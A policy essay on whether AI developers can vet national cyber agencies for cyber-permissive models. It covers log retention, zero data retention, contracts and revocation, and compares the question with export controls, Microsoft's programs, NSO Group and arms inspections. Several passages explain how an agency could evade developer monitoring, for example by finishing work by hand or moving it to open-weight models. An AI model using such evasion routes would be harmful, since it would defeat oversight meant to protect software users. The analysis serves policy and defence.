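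*NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's role is also expanding into testing, with the agency playing a key part in the American government's voluntary program for testing new models. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Cyber Command asked for $138 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2027, up from $5 million the year before. The budget documents justify the money largely on defensive grounds, such as spotting malicious activity and responding faster than people can, so the label alone doesn't show how much would pay for attacks.

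### AI agents at Crossed Swords

Crossed Swords is an annual exercise that trains penetration testers, forensics specialists and military staff to attack computer systems. Participants plan an operation, break into simulated systems, avoid detection and coordinate with their commanders, sometimes alongside units that carry out a physical raid. The organizer is the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Estonia, a research and training center that NATO accredits and member countries fund. The center also runs Locked Shields, a better-known exercise in which national teams defend simulated networks.

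According to OpenAI, participants in the new Daybreak stream at the 2026 exercise built AI agents that worked beside them as operators, and the training emphasized keeping people in control. OpenAI doesn't say which countries took part in the stream or how well the agents performed.

This use fits within a program for defenders, since OpenAI already allows authorized red teaming and the targets were part of the exercise. But unlike a company's penetration testers, who go back to testing clients who have hired them, some military participants may go back to units that attack foreign networks. They would keep their experience of building an agent that breaks into systems, even if they lost access to Daybreak. Nothing public suggests that anyone has used these agents in a real operation.

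### The arguments for and against keeping them together

Supporters of co-location argue that defenders learn from attackers. People who break into networks know which weaknesses can be exploited in practice and which look alarming but rarely matter. Alexander told the 2026 gathering of former directors that the 2008 breach was contained and patched within 42 hours, and that no one else in the world could have done it. He was judging an agency he had run, but it is plausible that people who write intrusion tools recognize them faster.

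Joshua Rudd, then the nominee to lead both the NSA and Cyber Command, argued for a shared commander. He told senators that separate leaders could let intelligence priorities and cyber operations diverge and delay responses, according to IANS's *NSA nominee urges speed, integration in US cyber defence*. He accepted that the government should keep reviewing the arrangement as Cyber Command matures. At his other hearing, he said the command needs both defensive and offensive capabilities, with civilian leaders deciding when to use offensive tools, as The Siasat Daily's *US warns cyber war already underway* reports.

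Skilled people are also scarce. Paul Nakasone, who led both the NSA and US Cyber Command until 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's board, said half of the US government's national security workforce is over 50, only 10% is under 30, and 13.5% could retire immediately. A country much smaller than the United States may have a few dozen people who can take apart a router's software, and dividing them between two agencies could leave neither able to do the job.

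Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, argued in 2018 that if the NCSC were independent, the rest of the intelligence community would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would be less likely to hear about them or influence what happened to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* quotes him as concluding that Britain would probably be less secure.

Critics reply that a defender who works for a spy agency has divided loyalties, and that companies and researchers will hesitate to tell the agency about their weaknesses. A bad decision to keep a flaw secret can also do great harm. The NSA kept a flaw in Windows secret for years, and its own defenders did not persuade it to report the flaw in time. It told Microsoft only after losing control of EternalBlue, the attack tool that used the flaw. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself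 the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May criminals and state hackers used it in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals and many other organizations.

Separation would probably not have prevented that, because NSA hackers already had the flaw. Levy is right that dividing an agency doesn't stop its spies from searching for flaws, but his argument supports showing defenders what the spies find, not the reverse. When a developer gives a cyber-permissive model to a national cyber agency, the defenders find the flaws first. The agency could let those flaws go straight to the maker of the affected product while its defenders kept their seat on the equities board. None of the published British, American or Canadian rules makes that distinction for flaws found with a developer's model.

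## Can checks designed for companies show what a state agency will do?

In April 2026 OpenAI was vetting government applicants the same way as commercial customers, according to a source in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). It was also starting to brief the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so that their agencies could pass the vetting and sign up. Governments now have a separate form, but OpenAI has not described any different checks for them.

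Checks designed for companies can show a developer that an agency is genuine and that outsiders cannot use its account. They show much less about what happens to a flaw after the agency finds it. This gap matters most with a co-located agency, whose defenders share an organization, a chain of command or staff with an offensive or intelligence unit.

| Control | What it establishes about a company | What it establishes about a state agency |
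|---|---|---|
| Identity | The company exists and the applicant works there | The agency exists and the applicant works there, but not which unit will use the results |
| Legitimacy of purpose | Security work is its business, and attacking strangers would be a crime | Defense is part of its job, and attacking foreign networks may be another lawful part |
| Permission to test the target | The company has attested that the owner agreed, and a client can confirm it | Clear for its own networks; for a product on general sale, permission covers the agency's copy, but the flaw is in every copy |
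| Account security | Outsiders cannot easily use the account | The same, but nothing about what staff do with the answers |
| Monitoring of prompts | The developer can spot suspicious patterns and ask about them | Often little, because secrecy rules may keep the prompts from the developer |
| Contract terms | A breach can bring a lawsuit, fraud charges and lost clients | A breach may cost little if the state ordered it, and the state may classify the evidence |
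| Revocation | The company loses the model and has no lawful use for attacks on strangers | The agency loses the model, keeps the flaws and may lawfully use them |

### Why identity is the easy part

A national cyber agency is much harder to fake than a company, which a fraudster can register in an afternoon. A real agency has a founding law, an official web domain and foreign counterparts who know its staff. A developer that doubts an applicant can also call the country's embassy.

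Knowing who a company is helps a developer mainly because a company that misuses a model risks prosecution and lost clients. An agency with the legal power to enter foreign networks risks neither by using that power. Its own courts will normally treat the operation as lawful, and foreign prosecutors can rarely reach its staff. The developer is more certain of the agency's identity than of the company's, but can infer less from it about how the agency will use the model.

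The check also covers the agency as a whole, and an administrator there decides which staff use the model. In a co-located agency, that administrator may answer to the same director as the people who break into foreign networks. An intelligence agency might also refuse to name its staff to a foreign company, so the developer would have to take the agency's word about them.

Even an honest administrator controls only who can log in. An analyst might spend two years with the defenders and then move to an offensive unit in the same building. She would lose her login but still remember which products had unfixed flaws. Supporters of housing the two units together count this exchange of knowledge as a benefit, so a developer can't expect the agency to prevent it.

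Account security carries over best from companies to states. Agencies that handle secrets already control their devices and buildings, and a hardware key works the same way for an analyst as for a bank employee. But GPT-6 Cyber uses a list of approved network addresses, and if an agency also used those addresses for other work, anyone who obtained the list could recognize its traffic. The agency could avoid this by setting aside separate addresses for the model.

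### When defense includes attack

A developer asks applicants what they intend to do with the model. A company that answers "defend our clients" cannot legally attack anyone else to do so. A state agency may truthfully answer "defend the country" while planning to break into a foreign hacking group's server to learn what the group will do next.

A source close to Anthropic made a similar argument about the NSA's reported use of Mythos. The source told the Financial Times that stronger cyber defense required offensive capabilities because adversaries could build similar AI tools, according to the Romanian outlet Mediafax's *Modelul AI care îngrijorează guvernele ajunge în mâinile serviciilor SUA*. If people close to a developer use "defense" this broadly, a promise of defensive use is a weak limit unless the contract defines the term.

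Developers' rules leave room for this disagreement. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy bars customers from compromising an information system. The ban also covers dual-use work done with malicious intent or "without proper authorization", but the policy's definition doesn't specify whose authorization counts. A government lawyer could argue that a minister's warrant is proper authorization, and few officials would describe their own operations as malicious. OpenAI's access terms are stricter and limit users to systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test.

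Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires the system owner's authorization before anyone looks for flaws in a system or exploits them. A foreign intelligence operation couldn't meet that condition, since the target doesn't know about the operation. But Anthropic reserves the right to sign contracts with some governments that adapt its restrictions to their "public mission and legal authorities", if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate.

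Anthropic has published what it considers before it makes such an exception. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lists five factors:

- whether the model suits the proposed use
- the agency's legal authorities
- the agency's willingness to keep talking to Anthropic
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes
- the degree of independent and democratic oversight

In the March 2026 version, Anthropic listed foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what it might allow, and kept its ban on malicious cyber operations. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a low level on Anthropic's risk scale, so they probably did not cover Mythos.

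These factors suit states better than a business registration does, because they include whether anyone outside the agency can hold it to account. But they don't predict whether the agency will keep a flaw secret. Canada would do well on them because of its public statute and outside review, yet that statute allows cyber operations abroad. Good oversight makes an agency more likely to obey its own law, so a developer still needs to read that law to see whether it permits the use the developer wants to prevent.

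### Permission to test a product

Permission is easiest to establish when a government tests its own systems. To test a hospital or a water company in the same country, the agency may need the owner's consent, or a law may allow the test without it. EU law, for example, lets national incident-response teams scan important organizations' publicly reachable systems without asking first, as long as the scan isn't intrusive. A developer could check whether such a law applies.

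Permission is harder to judge for products on general sale. CERT Polska searched for flaws in MikroTik's routers on machines in its own laboratory, which both companies' rules allow because they permit security work on systems the tester owns. MikroTik's other customers had no say, although their routers had the same flaws. The rules protect the machine being tested, but a zero-day mainly endangers other people's machines.

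An offensive unit preparing to enter a foreign network might buy the same router as a defender, build the same kind of laboratory and ask the model the same questions. If users may test only equipment they own, the unit would comply until it used the exploit on somebody else's router, and by then it might not need the model. Limiting access to approved uses would not prevent this if the router were the approved target. A dishonest penetration-testing firm could use the same method, but its break-in would be a crime.

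A developer could catch an agency that points the model directly at a live foreign system. OpenAI's published example from GPT-5.5-Cyber contained no check on who owned the target, so the developer would have to notice the address in the logs. A foreign address would still be weak evidence of misuse, because embassies run networks abroad and investigators often have to examine an attacker's server in another country to understand an intrusion.

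### The conflict over logs

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they need to see what users do over time. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either question could come from a defender, but together they may point to an attack. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its 30-day retention rule, which it expected customers to dislike.

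A national cyber agency has good reasons to refuse to let an AI company keep and read its prompts. They may include the source code of a tax system, a list of unpatched machines, or the clues that made its analysts suspect a break-in. Anyone who read them could learn where the country is vulnerable. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so a US court or agency might compel them to hand over the records. Another state's spies might also steal the records. Some agencies may not be legally allowed to show classified material to a foreign company, even one they trust.

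A developer can infer little from a request for secrecy, because a defender protecting ministries would make one, and so would an agency hiding that it was studying a router widely used in a rival's government offices.

Zero data retention gives customers much of the secrecy they want. OpenAI otherwise keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Under zero data retention, automated systems still check each request as it arrives, but nobody at OpenAI can compare it with earlier requests.

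OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing to restore some of that comparison. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the content stays on servers the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems search related requests for patterns of misuse. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert and can act on that information. The customer gets the full alert and decides whether to share the content.

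Sending the full alert to the customer should work well for a bank, whose managers want to know if an employee is misusing the account. But if a state agency has decided to pass software flaws to its offensive unit, the full alert goes to the organization that made that decision. OpenAI might see a severe alert about exploit development, but an approved red team may well trigger the same alert in its ordinary work. If OpenAI asked for the content, the agency could say it was classified.

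OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff could then read content that the classifiers had flagged. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, so an agency misusing the models would know to stop before the change.

| Arrangement | What the developer can see | Can the developer end access? |
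|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted access | Prompts and answers, usually for 30 days | Yes |
| Zero data retention | Results of automated checks on single requests | Yes |
| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Category and severity of alerts, including patterns across requests | Yes |
| Classified military network, as Anthropic describes it | Nothing | No |

Running a model through a cloud company can also reduce what the developer sees. Under its terms for customers on Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) received data such as the volume of use, but not the content, and customers had to cooperate with reasonable requests for information. A company that wants to keep its account might answer such a request, but an agency could again cite secrecy.

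### Local storage and classified networks

Some governments want their data to stay in their own country, often called sovereign hosting. OpenAI will store customers' content in Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and several other places, but it offers local processing only in the United States, Europe and, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates. A British agency could therefore store its prompts in Britain while servers elsewhere processed them. Account information and usage statistics may also leave the region.

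Developers generally have less oversight when data is stored locally. OpenAI customers who want their data stored outside the United States need approval for special retention terms, which in most regions means either zero data retention or a similar arrangement that keeps content out of the monitoring logs. OpenAI still runs the model and can cut a customer off, so local storage gives a government only limited sovereignty. To prevent a cutoff, a government would have to run the model on servers it controls, and the developer could then no longer see how the model was used.

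One example is the American military's use of Claude. In late 2024, Anthropic made Claude available on a platform run by the software company Palantir and approved for data up to "secret", according to Scientific American. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company later told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon had deployed its models, it had no visibility into them, no technical means of controlling them and no "kill switch". *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes a statement by Ramasamy, written for the company, that its staff cannot log in to change or disable the models during an operation. Anthropic can supply updates only with the approval of the government and the cloud provider, and it cannot see what military users type.

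Anthropic had an interest in making these claims. The Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk, and according to Newsday, the filing was meant to show that the company could not manipulate Claude on classified networks. But Anthropic made the claims in court, where a false statement would have had serious consequences, and they fit what a military would want from a classified system. With such a system, Anthropic could not use its own records to learn whether the customer had moved from defending its networks to attacking others.

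Developer staff inside the agency, like the Anthropic engineers reportedly at the NSA, might see more. But they normally can't discuss classified work with colleagues who lack clearance, so the developer's safety team might learn nothing from them.

### Contracts and revocation

Without logs, a developer depends heavily on the contract. A company executive who signs a false attestation risks a fraud case, but an official who does so on orders may have the state's protection. A supplier can often sue a foreign government over a commercial contract, but the government can classify the evidence the supplier would need.

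Governments also bargain differently from companies. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic make Claude available for "all legal purposes", according to The Decoder. Under that condition, the customer's own law would determine how the model may be used, so a developer's restrictions could not prevent a state from using it in attacks that its law permits. Anthropic refused over concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the department threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, Anthropic answered that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on either issue.

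Anthropic held to its terms under pressure from the Pentagon, which is some evidence that a developer can. But the government rejected those terms openly. A government that signed the terms and secretly broke them would be harder to confront, particularly on a network that Anthropic cannot see. Most foreign governments have less power over an American company than the Pentagon does, though they can still threaten its sales or open a regulatory investigation.

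A contract can influence officials who want to follow the rules. If it forbids the agency to share unpatched flaws with offensive units, a defender can cite that clause to refuse a colleague's request. But national procedures may override the contract. For example, Canada's Cyber Centre probably could not promise an AI developer that it would immediately report every flaw to the affected software's maker unless its parent agency, CSE, exempted those flaws from its equities framework.

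A developer can technically revoke access while it hosts the model, but the best-known case did not follow from misuse. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in June, in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, that parts of the NSA had lost the model because of a government decision. Foreign customers of American developers face the same risk, so an agency might lose access without having broken any rule.

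A developer might hesitate to revoke a national cyber agency's access on suspicion, because doing so would in effect accuse a government of lying and might leave hospitals with weaker protection during an attack. The agency would also keep every flaw, script and exploit it had already found or produced. A company that loses access keeps these too, but cannot lawfully use them to attack others. For an agency with offensive powers, the threat of revocation therefore mostly guards against the exploitation of flaws it hasn't found yet.

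### Thirty missing reports

In a hypothetical example, an agency accepts full logging. After a year, the developer compares the logs with the reports that software makers received. The logs contain 200 serious flaws that the agency's analysts confirmed, but the makers received 170 reports. The developer wants to know whether the agency kept the other 30 flaws for its own operations.

Two very different agencies could produce this result. Agency A reports everything it should, while Agency B keeps six flaws for intelligence work.

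| What happened to the 30 flaws (invented numbers) | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared a cause with another flaw, so one report covered both | 11 | 8 |
| The maker already knew | 6 | 5 |
| Nobody maintains the product any more | 4 | 3 |
| The government wrote the software and fixed it itself | 5 | 4 |
| The agency was still preparing the report at the end of the year | 4 | 4 |
| The agency kept the flaw secret for intelligence work | 0 | 6 |
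| Total missing | 30 | 30 |

The developer can learn almost nothing from the total, because a 15% gap is easy to explain. Duplicates alone made up more than a fifth of Anthropic's own public register. An agency that removed duplicates before counting would have a smaller gap, but few organizations count in exactly the same way.

With full logs and good public records, the developer could explain many of the missing reports itself. It could check whether two findings involve the same faulty line of code, whether a flaw was already public, and whether a product's maker had abandoned it. That would account for 21 of Agency A's missing reports and 16 of Agency B's. Four delayed reports from each agency would arrive a few months later. Agency A would then have five reports still missing, all about flaws in government software, and Agency B would have ten, six of them about flaws in commercial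 products.

The developer would now have good reason to question Agency B, but could not prove anything. The agency might reply that it had reported the six flaws through another country's team, or that the maker had asked for silence until a patch was ready. It might also have decided after further testing that the flaws were harmless. The developer could ask the maker, but that would disclose a customer's confidential finding. Even if the maker had never heard of the flaws, the developer could not tell whether the agency had withheld them deliberately or its email had been lost. An analyst who secretly sold flaws to a broker would leave the same gap in reporting, and the agency might not know.

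The figure of 170 could also be misleading in the other direction. Makers record the reports they receive but usually don't know which tool the finder used. If analysts had found 20 of the reported flaws without the model, only 150 reports would match the logs, and 50 would be missing. To check, the developer would have to match the flaws one by one, with every maker's cooperation.

This test gives the developer more information than it might have in practice. Under zero data retention, it would not have the 200 findings. With Private Safety Processing, it would have alerts by category and severity, which it could not match to particular flaws.

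### A flaw that no log records

Suppose instead that the agency reports all 200 flaws and the totals match. During the year, one of its analysts asked the model to explain how a router handles logins and to label the functions in the router's compiled code. The model pointed her to the part that processes unusual usernames. She then closed the session and used a debugger (a tool for running a program step by step) to find a serious flaw in that part of the code.

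The analyst's logs contain a few questions about how a router works but not the flaw she found, so nobody notices that the router's maker never received a report. The model may still have saved her weeks of work. She wasn't necessarily hiding anything. CERT Polska's team also combined the models' analysis with its own.

The comparison can therefore put an upper limit only on how many of the flaws in the logs an agency kept. That limit is the number still unexplained, which is ten for Agency B. It doesn't cover flaws that the model helped to find but that never appeared in the logs. An agency that knew about the test could finish its most valuable work by hand, or move it to an open-weight model on its own machines. Developers would mostly catch agencies that were careless or had never thought of the flaws as something to hide.

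### Do skilled states gain much from access?

One reply is that states with skilled hackers could attack anyway. The NSA kept a Windows flaw secret for years before WannaCry exploited it in 2017, long before AI models could find such flaws. If an agency already has many ways into a network, a model that finds another may add little risk. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm the agency could do with access minus the harm it could do without it.

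The argument is more convincing because an attacker can get by with one working flaw in a router, while a defender wants to find all of them. Ten more flaws are therefore more useful to the defender than to a spy who already has a way in. And if an agency finds a flaw and keeps it secret, users are no worse off than if nobody had found it, until someone exploits or steals it.

But skilled agencies do seem to want these models for offense, if the Financial Times report about the NSA is right. The NSA may have mainly wanted speed or lower costs, but either would let an agency do more harm. A team that needed three months to prepare an attack on one product might prepare attacks on five in the same time. Attackers also need new flaws more often as defenders use AI to patch faster.

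Open-weight models are another reason to think that access adds little to what a state can already do. AISI found one that was only months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, and any state with enough hardware and competent staff can run such a model without a contract or usage logs. This argument applies to more countries than the one about existing tools, but it also weakens the case for giving their defenders access, since they could use the same open models.

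How well the marginal-risk argument holds depends on the state:

- **Large, established offensive services**, such as those of the United States, Britain and China, gain little new ability from access, though they may gain speed. The argument is strongest here. Developers may still have other reasons to refuse a state, including who its targets are.
- **Small but capable services** have few experts, which limits how many attacks they can prepare, and a cyber-permissive model relieves the shortage. For them the argument is much weaker, although the same shortage makes access valuable to their defenders.
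- **Governments that buy their hacking tools** have the money and the will to attack but cannot build the tools themselves. Access could give them an ability they lack, so the argument fails. Without skilled staff they would probably gain less than the test results suggest, but the models now finish some whole intrusions without human help.
- **States with no offensive unit** do not need the argument, because nobody in the government has a lawful use for a kept flaw. A developer would worry more about theft, a corrupt official, or pressure from a stronger ally that wants the findings.

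A developer would have to judge whether an applicant's government has an offensive cyber unit, and controls designed for companies don't provide that information. States conceal their offensive units, and a government without one can create one by hiring 30 people. Access to the model could help it do so if the defenders' first year of work trained the new unit's staff.

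## What happened when governments were vetted for cyber tools before?

Suppliers of other tools that serve both defense and attack have also had to consider what foreign governments would do with them. The United States has had export rules specifically for hacking tools since 2022. Microsoft has let governments read its source code since 2003, and it warns selected security firms about flaws before it patches them. NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, says it sells only to governments it has vetted. Arms exporters inspect some weapons after delivery.

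### License Exception ACE

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that agree on which arms and dual-use goods to control, then write the controls into their own laws. In 2013 it added controls on systems that create, deliver and direct "intrusion software", and on the technical knowledge needed to develop such software. Intrusion software gets past a device's defenses to take data or change how the device runs.

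The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, first tried to apply the Wassenaar control in May 2015. Its proposal in the Federal Register (2015), the US government's official gazette, would have required a license for every destination except Canada. Many of the almost 300 comments warned that the rule could cripple legitimate security research. According to the Federal Register (2022), the United States then renegotiated the Wassenaar text. From December 2017, the control no longer covered technical knowledge that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an incident. BIS published a new rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. It settled the final wording that May.

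The new rule came with License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets exporters send intrusion tools to most of the world without applying for a license but is stricter about governments. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* currently defines a "government end user" as any national, regional or local body that provides a governmental function or service, and anyone acting on its behalf. The term covers international governmental organizations, state research institutes, and utilities in which a government controls at least 25% of the votes. The tools a government end user may receive depend on its country's group.

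| Recipient | What ACE allows without a license |
|---|---|
| Any state body in a country outside Groups D and E | All the controlled tools |
| National incident-response team in a Group D country that is also in Group A:6 | All the controlled tools, for responding to incidents, disclosing flaws or investigating incidents |
| Police and courts in the same countries | Only "digital artifacts" (traces found on a hacked system) from attacks on banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of US companies |
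| Any other state body in Group D | Nothing |
| Anyone in Group E (Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria) | Nothing |

Group D combines five lists, which cover national security, nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile concerns, and US arms embargoes. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* names 47 countries and territories, among them China, Russia, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Taiwan. A government can therefore lose access to intrusion tools over missiles and regain it for reasons unrelated to hacking, as the United Arab Emirates did in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) took the country off the chemical and missile lists, citing its military partnership with the United States, its investments there and its improved export controls. Emirati state bodies can now receive intrusion tools under ACE.

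Outside Group D, the exception treats all state bodies alike, so an exporter may send the same tool to Britain's NCSC and to its offensive National Cyber Force. The main safeguard is a clause that withdraws the exception if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the tool will be used on a system without the owner's authorization. Read literally, that would rule out a sale for foreign espionage. But the clause depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the sale, and when companies asked how they would have "reason to know", BIS referred them to its general know-your-customer guidance.

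For Group D countries, ACE comes closer to separating a state's defenders from its other units. HSF Kramer's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2021) listed Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan as the countries in both Group D and Group A:6, though Cyprus has since left Group D. BIS's first version of ACE failed to separate incident responders from police in those countries, accidentally letting police and courts receive every controlled tool. BIS corrected the error in May 2022.

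The exception for incident-response teams depends on a team's function, regardless of which agency houses it. If a Group D country moved its team into its signals-intelligence agency, the team would still qualify on paper. BIS's other categories are no better for identifying defenders. *Government end users*, which BIS wrote for encryption products, puts national IT agencies in the same "more sensitive" class as intelligence services, the armed forces and police.

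BIS paid more attention to intermediaries. One company complained that it would have to check whether foreign researchers worked for a government before talking to them. BIS agreed that this would sometimes be necessary, but kept the rule so that Group D governments couldn't get tools through contractors. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) describes an American planning to train a corporate partner's defenders in a Group D country. The trainer needs a license if that country's officials, or consultants working for its government, attend. AI developers face the same problem with vendors that use their models for a ministry.

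ACE covers tools but not what people find with them. BIS says it does not control exploits themselves or information about the discovery of a flaw, although military exploits may fall under separate arms rules. It also says that running penetration-testing software from a server in the United States is not an export, so a rule of this kind largely excludes hosted services. The exception's text doesn't require exporters to report their sales or check on buyers afterwards, so a government's misuse would normally be discovered only by accident.

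### Microsoft's source code

Microsoft launched the Government Security Program in 2003 so that governments could inspect Windows before trusting it (Microsoft, 2003). NATO signed at the start, as did Atlas, a Russian organization authorized by FAGCI, then Russia's agency for government communications and signals intelligence. Britain joined the same month with a single agreement that Microsoft (2003) said covered all the country's "appropriate agencies".

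The published entry criteria mostly concern legal standing and confidentiality. According to Microsoft's *Program Overview*, a member must be a legal entity of a national government or a recognized international organization, and must be able to sign on that government's behalf. It must also comply with "permitted law enforcement activities" and protect confidential information. None of the criteria address whether the member attacks other countries' networks, and the page lists national defense agencies among the typical participants. One agency can sponsor others if it takes responsibility for their compliance, so a single signature could cover both defenders and spies.

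Microsoft's *Government Security Program* includes over 100 agencies from more than 40 countries and international organizations. Members can view selected code through a read-only web portal or study it in more depth at secure centers. Fortune (2016) reported plans for a center in Beijing, and an older overview of the program lists one in China.

Microsoft had commercial reasons to admit governments that it might not have trusted with an attack tool. Atlas's director said in 2003 that the lack of source code had limited Russian officials' use of Microsoft products. The program was also less risky than access to a cyber-permissive model, because agencies had to find any flaws in the code themselves. An agency that found a flaw and kept it secret would probably leave no trace, so the absence of a known scandal is weak evidence that the vetting worked. AI models that read code quickly make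 access to source code more valuable than it was in 2003.

### Early warnings and two suspected leaks

Microsoft vets companies for its Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives security vendors details of flaws shortly before the monthly patches so that they can prepare protections for their customers. According to an older version of the program's page, the entry tier got 24 hours' notice and the next tier got five days. Members sometimes also receive proof-of-concept tools. The contract forbids them to take part in attacks, and 10 and 30 days after each release they must report what they did with the data. Few of AI developers' published trusted-access terms include similar requirements.

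MAPP's best-documented failure was in March 2012. Two days after Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature, code that crashed unpatched machines was circulating in public. Microsoft wrote in *Proof-of-Concept Code Available for MS12-020* (2012) that the details appeared to match what MAPP partners had received. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the code contained a data packet written by Luigi Auriemma, who discovered the flaw. He had sent the packet to the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and had reported this one to Microsoft.

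In May 2012, *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced that Microsoft had expelled the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech for breaching its confidentiality agreement. The packet is good evidence that somebody leaked the material, since nobody would have reproduced it by chance. But several parties had handled it, and, as Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak* noted, Microsoft did not explain how it had identified DPTech. Nothing Microsoft published suggests that the Chinese state was involved.

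The evidence is weaker for later leaks. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) writes that Microsoft reportedly suspected a Chinese member of passing on details of the Exchange email server flaws that hackers used against tens of thousands of organizations in 2021. In July 2025, Microsoft cut back Chinese members' access after a series of attacks on its SharePoint software. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that this followed an investigation into whether a leak had led to the attacks, but does not say the investigation found one.

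Microsoft based the restriction on the laws that members are subject to, so it didn't have to prove a leak. The limit applies in countries where companies must report flaws to their government, as China has required since 2021. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* reports that about a dozen Chinese firms were members. They now get a general written description at the same time as the patch, and no longer get proof-of-concept code. Honest firms in these countries lose access too, but they could not have promised to keep the information from the state. An AI developer could similarly ask whether any law or internal procedure obliges a national cyber agency to share unpatched flaws with an intelligence service. That is easier to check than the agency's intentions, although the check would miss secret rules.

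### NSO Group

NSO's main product, Pegasus, takes over a phone and copies its messages, calls and location. Customers are intelligence services, police and military bodies, and Israel's defense ministry must license each export. Under the human rights policy NSO adopted in 2019, staff assess a country's record before a sale, a committee can refuse it, and the contract limits use to serious crime and terrorism. In its first transparency report, in June 2021, NSO reported 60 customers in 40 countries. It said it had turned down more than $300 million in sales over human rights and had disconnected five customers since 2016.

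Vetting on this scale still let through many customers who abused the product. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, analyzed an attempt to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, and concluded that the UAE government was probably responsible. In 2021 a group of news organizations investigated a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's clients had selected. Amnesty International examined 67 phones whose numbers were on the list and found signs of Pegasus on 37. NSO denied that the list was connected to its customers' targets, but its denial would not explain the traces on the phones.

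Democratic governments also misused Pegasus. Poland's prosecutor general told parliament in 2024 that Polish services had used it on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Many may have been genuine suspects, but researchers had already identified victims including Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the opposition's election campaign when his phone was hacked. A developer judging Poland by its EU membership or its elections would not have foreseen this misuse. CERT Polska was not one of the services involved, which shows why it matters which body within a state gets access.

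NSO had little ability to catch abuse on its own and depended on the governments it suspected to supply the evidence. It said it did not operate the system for its customers or see their targets' data, and that customers had to hand over their logs if it opened an investigation. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI gets alerts without having to ask for them, though it too needs the customer's consent to see the content.

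Outsiders imposed most of the penalties. In November 2021, the Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, so American companies need a license to supply it. The department said governments had used NSO's tools against officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers. A month later, Reuters reported that someone had used Pegasus to hack the phones of at least nine State Department employees based in Uganda or working on it.

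WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019 for using its service to target about 1,400 phones. NSO argued that it shared the legal immunity of the governments it worked for. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. In December 2024, the trial judge held NSO liable for hacking and for breaching WhatsApp's terms. A jury awarded about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages in May 2025. That October, the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp, and NSO appealed. The rulings suggest that a government customer's immunity won't automatically protect its supplier, though an AI company would be in a different position if it had blocked attacks and an agency had evaded its safeguards.

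### Counting weapons after delivery

The United States uses two programs to check on arms after exporting them. The State Department's Blue Lantern covers weapons that companies sell directly to foreign buyers, and the Pentagon's Golden Sentry covers sales between governments. For sensitive items such as Stinger and Javelin missiles or night-vision devices, American staff check serial numbers against delivery records and inspect the storage sites. Recipients have to account for any missiles they fire. A missing missile leaves a gap in the inventory that inspectors can ask about.

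Even taking inventory is difficult in wartime. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in closely monitored equipment sent to Ukraine. He did not examine whether anyone had diverted it, and inspectors had good reason to stay away from the front. Inventories also can't detect misuse of equipment that a state still has. In 2018 Guatemalan forces drove American-supplied jeeps past the office of a UN-backed anti-corruption commission in what looked like intimidation, and a later inventory would still have accounted for every jeep. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2022 that the Pentagon had never evaluated whether Golden Sentry could give reasonable assurance that partners used equipment only as intended.

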